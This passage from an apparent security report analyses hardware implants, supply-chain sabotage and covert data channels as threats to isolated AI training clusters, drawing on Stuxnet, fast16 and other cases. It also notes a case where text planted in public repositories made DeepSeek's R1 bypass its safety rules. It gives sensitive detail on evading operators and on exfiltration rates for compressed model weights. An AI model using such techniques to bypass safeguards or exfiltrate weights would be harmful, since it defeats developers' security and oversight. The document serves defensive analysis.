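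The Task Force wants AI companies to prepare now so that they can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may work for staff rules and network connections, but a company would probably be air-gapping many machines it had bought under weaker rules, along with any implants already in them.

### Where the assessments agree

RAND, the Task Force, and Banerjee and Aarne all treat capable states as the most serious attackers, insiders as a major danger, and suppliers as a realistic way in. RAND and the Task Force both consider an isolated network necessary but not sufficient against top-priority operations. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the Task Force took its model of the attacker and its security levels from RAND, Banerjee and Aarne cite the RAND report, and at least three security executives advised both RAND and the Task Force.

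These assessments draw little on observed attacks against AI developers. RAND noted in 2024 that real-world examples of attacks specific to AI were scarce, and its evidence comes mostly from breaches of other kinds of organisation. The main real case in *AI Integrity* is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that gave DeepSeek's R1 model a way around its safety rules. That attack used poisoned data and no hardware. None of these assessments cites a known hardware or firmware implant in a cluster that trains AI models.

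## Recorded cases of implants and sabotage in trusted equipment

As of December 2026, no confirmed hardware or firmware implant in an AI training cluster is on public record. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on other equipment that its owners trusted. Attackers compromised embassy typewriters and network routers to get information, and pagers, the controllers of a uranium plant, and computers that ran engineering simulations to do damage. The attacks on the controllers and simulation computers used malicious software rather than hidden hardware or altered firmware, but they are the best evidence of what sabotage inside a closed site looks like.

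### The embassy typewriters

From 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence collected text from electric typewriters as staff typed it at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The typewriters had no network connection, so in that respect they were as isolated as an air-gapped computer. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the 16 implants that the agency eventually found. Each sat inside a metal bar that looked solid, sensed the movements of the typing mechanism, and sent the results to a nearby listening post in short radio bursts.

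Soviet officers most likely fitted the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the job in half an hour. Investigators found no sign that any American had helped.

American inspectors came close to finding the implants in 1978. They found an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. A technician also examined the typewriters, but he X-rayed only the power system because he assumed any bug would be there. He missed the implants, which ran on batteries in that period. The Soviets could also switch the implants off remotely when inspectors were nearby, and they hid the transmissions among local television signals.

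The successful search began with a warning from an ally that had found a different implant in its own embassy. According to the Crypto Museum website, the ally was France and the implant was in a teleprinter. In 1984 the NSA replaced nearly all the electronic equipment in the Moscow embassy and shipped about 11 tons of it home. About 25 people took the equipment apart and compared X-rays of each item with a known standard. One evening in July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. He later attributed the discovery to luck. Many of his colleagues had expected to find a bug in the cipher equipment.

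Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. The FBI tried to establish where each typewriter had stood and who had used it, but Maneki reports that the State Department destroyed its records every two years. An AI developer that kept no record of which parts were in which servers would similarly struggle to determine which training runs an implant had affected.

### Tampering before delivery

The NSA has used deliveries in the same way against other countries. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA article from June 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how agency staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, took them to a secret site, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Its photograph shows people opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment.

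The agency used the implants for espionage, to get into networks that it found hard to enter from outside. The article mentions one implant that first made contact several months after it was installed. The implants reported back over the network connections of the equipment they were in, which an air gap would have blocked. The public learned of the practice from the leak rather than from a customer who had found an implant. Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama. It is still not known how many shipments the agency altered.

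Israel used a supplier to carry out sabotage in Lebanon. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at about the same time. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Two months later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the operation.

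Hezbollah had turned to pagers because mobile phones are easy to track. The devices carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Hungary had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said the firm was only a trading intermediary. It is still not entirely clear who built the pagers or where. The explosives were already inside when Hezbollah took delivery, and its members carried the pagers for months. The group had good reason to expect an attack, yet Reuters reported that it had put the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious.

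The attackers set off the explosions at a time they chose by sending the pagers a message. An air gap would block such a message, so an attack on an isolated site has to start without one.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet malware targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the control systems there had no internet connection. Somebody therefore had to carry the malware in, perhaps without knowing it.

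Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, concludes that someone with the right access had to install the early version of Stuxnet directly, probably on a portable computer used to program the plant's controllers, or pass on a USB stick with an infected file. The later version copied itself across local networks and between USB sticks. Langner suspects that by then the attackers could no longer reach the computers of authorised staff.

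Several accounts say a Dutch agent delivered Stuxnet. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Zetter, says that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet and that a Dutch mole secretly installed it in the autumn of 2007. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) relays a report by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that the man was an engineer who installed equipment containing the malware. OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* identifies the equipment as a water pump, but says it is unclear what the engineer knew or exactly how the malware got in. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* discusses the argument that de Volkskrant's report started in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services knew and whether they had properly informed ministers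 and parliament. If the pump account is correct, Stuxnet entered an isolated site inside ordinary plant equipment.

Once inside, Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges in two ways, which popular accounts often merge. The early version closed valves to raise the gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. The later version ran the centrifuges about a third too fast for 15 minutes and, roughly a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that this version did not replay readings. It suspended the controller's normal program, so any display that relied on the controller would have stayed frozen at the last normal speed. A frozen value looked right because the speed hardly ever changes in normal operation.

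Iran's centrifuges broke often even without sabotage, and operators were used to replacing them. Langner argues that both attacks were meant to wear the machines out early and puzzle the engineers rather than wreck the plant at once, since the sudden loss of hundreds would have led to an investigation and exposed the operation.

Estimates of the damage rest on indirect evidence. Albright and colleagues used international inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the inspectors put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. Iran therefore seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth within a few months. Stuxnet could reasonably explain this, but so could a batch of badly made centrifuges. The plant's output of enriched uranium still rose over the same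 period, though it stayed far below the centrifuges' design capacity. According to Langner, nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

The Stuxnet attack on Natanz needed information that was very hard to get. International inspectors did not know which devices controlled the centrifuges' speed, but Stuxnet's makers apparently did. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which by Langner's analysis would have made the valve attack useless.

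Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It came to light in 2010, when a small Belarusian antivirus company examined the later version, which had spread to computers outside Natanz and, according to Zetter, made some of them crash. In 2007, someone had uploaded a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner thinks researchers might never have identified the early version if the more conspicuous later one had not led them to it.

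Natanz may also have been sabotaged through hardware. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service tampered with Turkish-made frequency converters at the site's pilot plant, which set the speed of the motors. The damage was limited, and far less is known about this episode than about Stuxnet.

### fast16 and wrong answers from working computers

The malware fast16, which dates from the same years as Stuxnet, is the closest known precedent for tampering with a training run because it changed the results of machines' calculations instead of breaking the machines, as Stuxnet did.

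*fast16* (2026), published that April by the security company SentinelOne, was the first public description of code compiled in 2005 that altered other programs as a Windows computer read them from disk. The code carried 101 rules for recognising particular sequences of instructions. One of the pieces of code it inserted only did arithmetic, rescaling the numbers in a program's internal tables. SentinelOne could not say for certain which programs were the targets, but the best matches were engineering tools, including LS-DYNA, a program for simulating crashes and explosions.

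Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed in May 2026 that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, and falsified simulations of the kind used to design nuclear weapons. The malware acted only when the program was modelling high explosives and the simulated material had become denser than uranium ever gets without an explosive shock. Simulations of car crashes would still have been correct, so an engineer who suspected the software and tested it on a familiar problem would probably have found nothing wrong.

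When the conditions were met, fast16 reduced some of the program's outputs, mainly the pressure in the material. In one routine, the reduction began at zero and grew with the simulated density, reaching 99% at twice the starting density. A tenth of the way along that range, the reported pressure would be about 10% too low. Another routine cut values to a tenth of their true size as soon as it took effect.

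David Albright, a physicist who also studied the damage from Stuxnet, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. But Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed individual outputs without changing related values. Both may be right, since the size of the error depended on how far a simulation went beyond the threshold.

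The usual way to catch such an error is to repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same local network, so a second computer there would probably have given the same wrong answer. It was built not to spread beyond that network, and it did not install where it detected any of 18 security products. SentinelOne notes that a check on a properly separate system would have exposed the sabotage. The servers of a training cluster usually run the same firmware and software, so a second run on the same cluster could also repeat an error.

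The malware contained rules tailored to up to ten builds of the simulation programs. Symantec found signs that its makers had added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the newer version for their strange results and gone back to the older one, leading the attackers to add rules for it. If so, the attackers knew which software their victims were using. None of the published analyses describes a way for fast16 to send information back to its makers, so they probably learned this from another source, such as a spy or a separate intrusion.

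No victim of the operation has come forward, and researchers have no infected machine to examine. Albright is confident that the target was Iran but cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers the operation almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. The main clue is a list of drivers in tools stolen from the NSA and leaked in 2017. The list includes an instruction for the agency's operators to ignore fast16 if they came across it. Zetter writes that the makers had to get into isolated networks, but this is also an inference, because nobody knows where the malware ran.

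Its effect is also disputed. SentinelOne raised the possibility that false results could lead to catastrophic failures in real equipment. Albright doubts the errors would have got that far. He expects the engineers saw their designs fail on screen, tried to fix a problem that did not exist, and lost time and morale. In Symantec's own test run, the material compressed more than it should have, but Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or merely odd results. An attacker who wanted only to waste the engineers' time would not have needed to control which of these they saw.

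The simulations that fast16 targeted resemble AI training in that both are long, expensive calculations that nobody can check by hand, run on machines whose owners assume the arithmetic is right. But fast16 altered finished commercial programs, which change far less often than a developer's training code. A false simulation result also misleads the engineer who reads it, whereas an error in training goes into the weights and affects every later step. Fast16 therefore shows that somebody built a tool for covertly corrupting valuable calculations, but not that the same approach would work on a model.

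### What each attack needed

| Case | Way in | Communication | Knowledge of the target | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters | Probably Soviet customs | Radio in and out | Typewriter model, US inspection methods | About 8 years |
| Intercepted routers | Shipping | Network in and out | Device model, recipient | Unknown; exposed by a leak |
| Pagers | Disguised supplier | Radio message in | What the buyer wanted | Months, until they exploded |
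| Stuxnet | A person, possibly with equipment | None needed | Detailed plant layout and controls | About 3 years |
| fast16 | Unknown | None known | Software versions, type of calculation | Over 20 years to public analysis |

The two theft operations needed a way to send data out. The typewriters had none, so the Soviets built one using radio. The three acts of sabotage didn't need to send anything back, which fits the argument that an air gap hinders theft more than sabotage. Five famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that states have done what the argument describes.

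The cases differed more in whether the attackers needed an insider. Nobody at the embassy or in Hezbollah had to cooperate, because the buyers brought the altered equipment in themselves. At Natanz, the attackers seem to have used an agent first and unwitting carriers later. An AI developer that vets its staff thoroughly would still be vulnerable to the method used on the typewriters and pagers.

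The subtler sabotage required more knowledge of the target. The pager attack required little more than knowing what Hezbollah would buy. Stuxnet and fast16 required experts who understood the victim's equipment in detail, and the attackers had to keep up with changes at the target or risk having no effect. These cases support the view that halting a cluster takes less knowledge than corrupting a training run unnoticed.

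### Attacks that nobody finds

The public record contains only the attacks that somebody discovered, exposed or admitted. Treating these as all the attacks that occurred is survivorship bias. The error is especially serious here because the most successful covert sabotage looks like bad luck, and a victim who blames a faulty part has no reason to report an attack.

None of the five cases came to light through the victim's routine checks. The typewriters were discovered after an ally's warning, the routers through a leak, Stuxnet because the infection spread, and the pagers when they exploded. SentinelOne found fast16 while searching collections of old malware for early uses of Lua, a scripting language, and a file path in the code then connected it to the leaked list of drivers. Someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal in 2017. According to Zetter, a SentinelOne researcher found it there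 in 2019, but he and a colleague spent years trying to work out its purpose and succeeded only with the help of AI. When SentinelOne published its analysis, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the file as malicious.

The bias also hides failures, such as an implant that breaks, sits in a server the buyer never switches on, or waits for conditions that never occur. The record therefore does not show how often states try such attacks or how often they succeed. It probably overstates the share of attacks that spread too far or caused visible harm, since those are the easiest to find.

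The lack of a confirmed case in AI clusters is weak evidence of safety. The typewriter implants went unnoticed for about eight years, and developers bought most of today's large clusters more recently than that. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that at least one such cluster had an implant, and only a 10% chance that an implant would have become public by now, hearing of none should lower the first estimate to about 47%. (The probability of an implant that is not public is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of no implant is 0.5, so the new estimate is 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.47.) The 50% is invented, and nothing in the record supports a high starting figure over a low one.

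Confirmed cases in ordinary servers are rare as well. One is iLOBleed, a malicious change to the firmware of server management controllers. The best-known allegation of a hardware implant is that Chinese agents hid spy chips in servers made by Supermicro, but no one has ever released such a chip for public examination.

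## Alleged implants that were never publicly shown

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that China's military had hidden spy chips in servers during manufacture. The servers' motherboards came from Supermicro, a Californian company whose boards were made in China. According to Meyer's summary of the story, *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (2018), agents disguised the chips as an ordinary component. Some of the boards were supposedly meant for American military and intelligence agencies, others for companies such as Apple. Bloomberg said the chips worked through the BMC and fetched more code from computers on the internet.

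SiliconANGLE's *Bloomberg claims China planted spy chips in servers used by Apple* (2018) notes that Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, three of them senior people at Apple. According to The Next Web (2018), Bloomberg also said that Apple had reported the chips to the FBI and that the resulting investigation was still open three years later.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story. Amazon said it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in any of its data centres. Gruber (2018), a technology writer, saw no room for an innocent misunderstanding. He argued that either Bloomberg was badly wrong about Apple and Amazon, or both companies had published plain falsehoods, a serious legal risk for listed companies. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, but neither agency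 said it had examined any boards itself.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security teacher and one of the few experts Bloomberg named, also had doubts. He said on the podcast Risky Business that the technical details closely matched hypothetical examples he had given the reporters. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the story plausible but did not believe it. He argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if malicious chips had been put on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one would already have appeared, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

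Independent researchers soon showed that such a chip could work. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated a proof of concept on a Supermicro board, interfering with the firmware that its BMC loaded. The following year, Monta Elkins soldered a chip about five millimetres across into a Cisco firewall and used it to gain administrator access. His tools and parts cost about $200. Both men had physical access to the equipment and only had to make one unit work, so their results provide little evidence about whether anyone could alter boards on a production line without the factory's customers noticing.

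An outside audit that Supermicro commissioned found no malicious chips on old or new boards, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* reports that Supermicro nonetheless moved its manufacturing out of China. Some US agencies kept buying its products, though reportedly for unclassified work.

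### The second Bloomberg story

Bloomberg made a broader claim in February 2021. In *The Long Hack* (2021), Robertson and Riley described three incidents. In 2010, the US Defense Department found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handled startup. In 2014, Chinese hackers got into Intel's network through a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015, the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had added an extra chip to one manufacturer's servers. The first would be a firmware implant, the second was an attack through a software update, and only the third involved added hardware.

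Bloomberg's 2021 follow-up was better sourced. It cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials on a long federal inquiry into the tampering, including an FBI investigation that began around 2012. It also quoted technology employees who said the FBI had briefed them. Schneier changed his mind, and in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) he described the hacking as fact and dated it back to at least 2008. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced. Supermicro (2021) called the story a "mishmash" of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA, which told Bloomberg that it could not confirm the incident had occurred. An intelligence agency might say the same about a real operation that was secret.

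Nobody has publicly shown an altered board in the eight years since the first story. The simplest explanation is that no boards were altered. Another is that the government has kept the evidence secret. The NSA published its history of the Moscow typewriter implants 28 years after finding them, so eight years of silence would not be unusual. A third is that the attackers altered very few boards and nobody outside government has examined the right ones.

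The plausibility of the third explanation depends on how many boards researchers have examined. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers altered 1,000 of 500,000 boards. Researchers who could recognise an altered board would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one if they examined 100 boards chosen at random, and about a 98% chance if they examined 2,000. Few customers take a server board apart to check whether it matches its design, so the lack of findings is only weak evidence that no boards were altered.

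This reasoning does not make the 2018 story credible, because Bloomberg reported that Apple and Amazon had found the chips. If so, many engineers must have handled the altered boards, yet none has come forward with a photograph. The 2018 account of what happened at those two companies is therefore more likely wrong than right. The wider claim, that China tampered with some Supermicro products and that officials knew, is easier to believe but still unproven. Researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in Supermicro's firmware, but these are not evidence of an added chip.

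### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export rules. Here, "backdoor" means a hidden way to access or control the chip, not hidden behaviour in a model. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned about technology for tracking the chip and shutting it down remotely.

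The regulator's public statement, which TRT World (2025) quoted in English, said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technologies as mature. The regulator published no test of an H20. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, so it should not be read as a finding against the company.

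The American statements the regulator cited were real. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into NVIDIA's products, and independent experts agreed. He planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which could reasonably worry a Chinese official.

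Both sides could be right on the narrow facts. A chip may have a unique identity, cryptographic keys and the ability to report on its own condition, which is most of what a tracking system needs, without containing any secret means of control. But outsiders can't verify NVIDIA's denial, because they can't read all the firmware on the chip or inspect its billions of transistors. The complaint and the denial are both weak evidence about whether an implant exists.

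China's later restrictions have had more to do with industrial policy. The United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers in late 2025, but Beijing held back on imports. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was preparing to admit limited numbers to ease a shortage of training capacity, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries came in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

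By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The report gives dependence on US technology as Beijing's reason and does not mention backdoors. Later that month, NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping these chips to China (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

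Officials reportedly made exceptions, telling companies that they could buy some H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. A tampered chip could do the most lasting harm during training, so either the officials do not much fear tampering or they need the computing power badly enough to accept the risk.

### Location checks in exported chips

The American proposals have advanced since the summons. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling by making the location of exported AI chips verifiable. It was close to passing in December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed it and related bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that his approval was the last one needed to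 attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Faisal's summary of the act mentions location tracking and inventory monitoring, but no power to disable a chip.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether this can be done. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements untested and "potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

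NVIDIA has since done part of this voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It gave no start date for the requirement. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool's records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department.

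The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the computer that queries it. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres, since the signal travels both ways. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country.

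An air-gapped cluster cannot respond to remote checks. The Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips, so an isolated site in the United States would be unaffected, but one abroad would need another way to comply. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets periodic on-site audits count as a security mechanism and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman objects that operators could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. Surprise visits would prevent this, but an isolated site would then have to admit outsiders at short notice.

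A publicly known location check is not an implant, but it adds firmware that serves the interests of someone other than the chip's owner, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in that firmware. The same features can also help the owner. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA offers the tool as a cryptographic check on a GPU's integrity as well.

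### Hidden trackers and undocumented radios

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but some were reportedly inside the servers. One source described seeing pictures and videos of resellers removing the trackers.

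This claim is more credible than the Supermicro story because it requires no exotic technology and fits an openly stated policy, although Reuters also relied on anonymous sources. A tracker reports a crate's location and doesn't need access to the server's data. But anyone who can open a server and hide a tracker in it has the access needed to hide a more harmful device.

In May 2025, two people told Reuters that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid, and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. The experts had reportedly also found such devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many units the experts had examined. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of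 the country's achievements.

These devices may have an innocent purpose. Manufacturers often include a modem for remote maintenance, and they may use one circuit board in several products without listing every part. The US Energy Department said that undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. For an isolated cluster, the presence of a radio matters more than its intended purpose. A cellular modem in a backup battery would be an outside connection unknown to the operator, and it could receive commands as well as send messages. It would not by itself reach the GPUs, but it could give a saboteur the remote trigger that an air gap is supposed to prevent.

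### Acting on claims that nobody can check

An operator buying hardware for an isolated site has to decide how to respond to such reports without knowing which are true. Dropping an accused supplier may not help much, because its replacement may have had less scrutiny. Supermicro's boards, for example, have at least been audited in response to the allegations. It is more useful to ask what each claim would mean for the site if it were true. An air gap would have cut off the chips in Bloomberg's 2018 story from the internet. An undocumented cellular radio would stay connected unless something blocked its signal, so it deserves attention even if the evidence is thin.

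Governments have their own reasons to take the possibility of implants seriously. American officials know that the NSA has intercepted and altered equipment in transit, and can assume that China would do the same. Chinese officials have read the leaked account of those interceptions, and members of Congress have since asked for tracking in the chips that China buys. China also depends on American industry for the most capable GPUs, while the United States depends on Chinese industry for many of the cheaper parts around them.

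A government can also gain from an accusation whether or not it is true. A warning about foreign chips helps Chinese chipmakers win customers, and one about Chinese inverters helps Western inverter makers. Governments have little reason to publish a specimen if that would reveal how their experts found it.

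## How much could leave an isolated site

An implant without an internet connection or its own radio can still send data out through a covert channel. These channels work in laboratories, but most are so slow that a large model would be far more likely to leave on a drive or hidden in a file that the operator chose to release.

### Covert channels

A covert channel needs a sender and a receiver. The sender is malicious code or hardware already inside the isolated machine. It varies something physical, such as the processor's workload, in a pattern that stands for ones and zeros. The receiver is a sensor close enough to measure the variation. Much of the published research comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews the main types of covert channel.

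Radio channels use the waves that wires and memory chips emit when data moves through them. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) made a computer's memory transmit by switching bursts of memory activity on and off. A software-defined radio, a receiver that a computer can tune to many frequencies, picked up 1,000 bits a second from three metres away, with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong. At seven metres it received 100 bits a second without errors. All three test machines were desktop PCs. At least one other team has reached 300,000 bits a second with emissions from memory.

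A metal enclosure blocks radio waves, but *ODINI* (2018) showed that low-frequency magnetic fields from a processor can pass through it. Magnetic channels are slower than radio and need a sensor nearby.

Sound channels usually rely on loudspeakers playing tones too high for people to hear. Removing the speakers is only a partial defence, since researchers have also sent data with the noise of fans, hard drives and power supplies. Light channels use screens or status lights. According to Guri's review, keyboard lights can send hundreds of bits a second to an optical sensor, and cameras can read some lights from tens or hundreds of metres away. *xLED* (2017) extended the idea to the lights on network routers, which blink constantly in normal use. Heat is by far the slowest medium. One computer warms up and cools down, and a temperature sensor in the computer beside it detects the changes.

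Power-line channels are the most relevant family for a cluster, because *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) tested one on a server as well as a desktop PC. Software varied the processor's workload, and a sensor clamped around the power cable measured the current. The PC sent 1,000 bits a second without errors. The server, an IBM machine with 12 processor cores, sent 200 bits a second with about 1% of them wrong, and at 500 a quarter were wrong. At the building's electrical panel, where other equipment added noise, the PC sent only 10 bits a second, and *PowerHammer* gives no result for the server.

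*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) demonstrates a more recent channel, which uses USB ports. A computer switched an attached device on and off so that a phone's charging symbol or a mouse's light encoded the data. The paper also compares the speeds of earlier channels, and several of the figures below come from that comparison.

| Channel | Rate, bits per second | Receiver | Time to send a 256-bit key |
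|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory | 1,000 at 3 m; 100 at 7 m | Software-defined radio | 0.3 to 3 seconds |
| Magnetic field from processor | Up to 5 | Phone close by | 51 seconds or more |
| Ultrasound | 10 to 166 | Speakers or headphones in the same room | 2 to 26 seconds |
| Power line, server | 200 | Sensor on the server's own cable | 1.3 seconds |
| Power line, desktop PC | 10 | Sensor at the building's panel | 26 seconds |
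| USB device switching | 0.2 to 1 | Phone, or a view of the device | 4 to 21 minutes |
| Heat | 1 to 8 per hour | Adjacent computer | 1.3 to 11 days |

None of these tests took place in a working data centre, where the different conditions would mostly hinder the sender. Guri and colleagues found that heavy calculation on the same machine sharply increased the errors in their power-line channel, and a training server is nearly always calculating. The noise of thousands of fans, pumps and power supplies would probably drown out many weak signals. However, the experiments used unmodified computers. A hardware implant could contain a purpose-built transmitter, like those in the Moscow typewriters, and might send faster and farther.

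### How long a model would take

A cryptographic key is a few hundred bits long, while a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Sending the whole model would take about 254 years at 1,000 bits a second, ten months at 300,000 and 93 days at one million.

A thief could shorten these times by compressing the model first. Ordinary compression leaves a model that still runs well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, using a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a short list of typical patterns, which cut the storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and then retrained the model on a billion words and word fragments. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from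 56.5% to 54.9%. The same retraining of random weights gave a score no better than guessing, so the knowledge had come from the compressed weights.

The result was worse for a model with seven billion weights. Its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink to a tenth of a bit per weight, but they based this on how closely the restored weights matched the originals and didn't test whether the restored model still worked.

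The reported compression ratios of 16 to 100 times use 16 bits per weight as the baseline, so they overstate the gain for a model already stored at 8 bits per weight. Compressing that model to 1.15 bits per weight is a sevenfold reduction.

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 10 bits/s | At 1,000 bits/s | At 1,000,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 | 26 seconds | 0.26 seconds | Under a millisecond |
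| Short text document | 40,000 | 67 minutes | 40 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Trillion weights, 0.1 bit each (unproven) | 10<sup>11</sup> | 317 years | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| Trillion weights, 1.15 bits each | 1.15 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3,600 years | 36 years | 13 days |
| Trillion weights, 8 bits each | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 25,000 years | 254 years | 93 days |

Even with strong compression, sending the model over the 1,000-bit-per-second channel in *RAMBO* would take decades, longer than the model would stay valuable. The 300,000-bit-per-second channel is more worrying, since it could send a model compressed to 1.15 bits per weight in about 44 days. An attacker would have to keep a receiver close to the machine all that time. Using many transmitters at once would shorten the time, but the attacker would need many compromised machines whose signals didn't interfere with one another.

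Stealing only part of a model helps a thief less than compressing it. Half the weights take half the time to send, but Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one. A thief would do better to steal something small and complete. A model with eight billion weights, at one byte each, would take about two years to send at 1,000 bits a second and 18 hours at one million. A thief who already had an earlier version of a model might need only the differences, if they compressed well. Training code and research notes are smaller still, and may be worth more than a model due to be replaced within months.

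### Drives, people and the finished model

Someone who takes an hour to carry a full one-terabyte drive out of the building moves data at an average of 2.2 billion bits a second, over two million times the top speed in *RAMBO*. Guri lists insiders among the ways data leaves isolated networks, and cites Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Harold Martin, three Americans who had authorised access to classified material. Snowden reportedly copied documents onto portable storage, and none of the three needed a covert channel.

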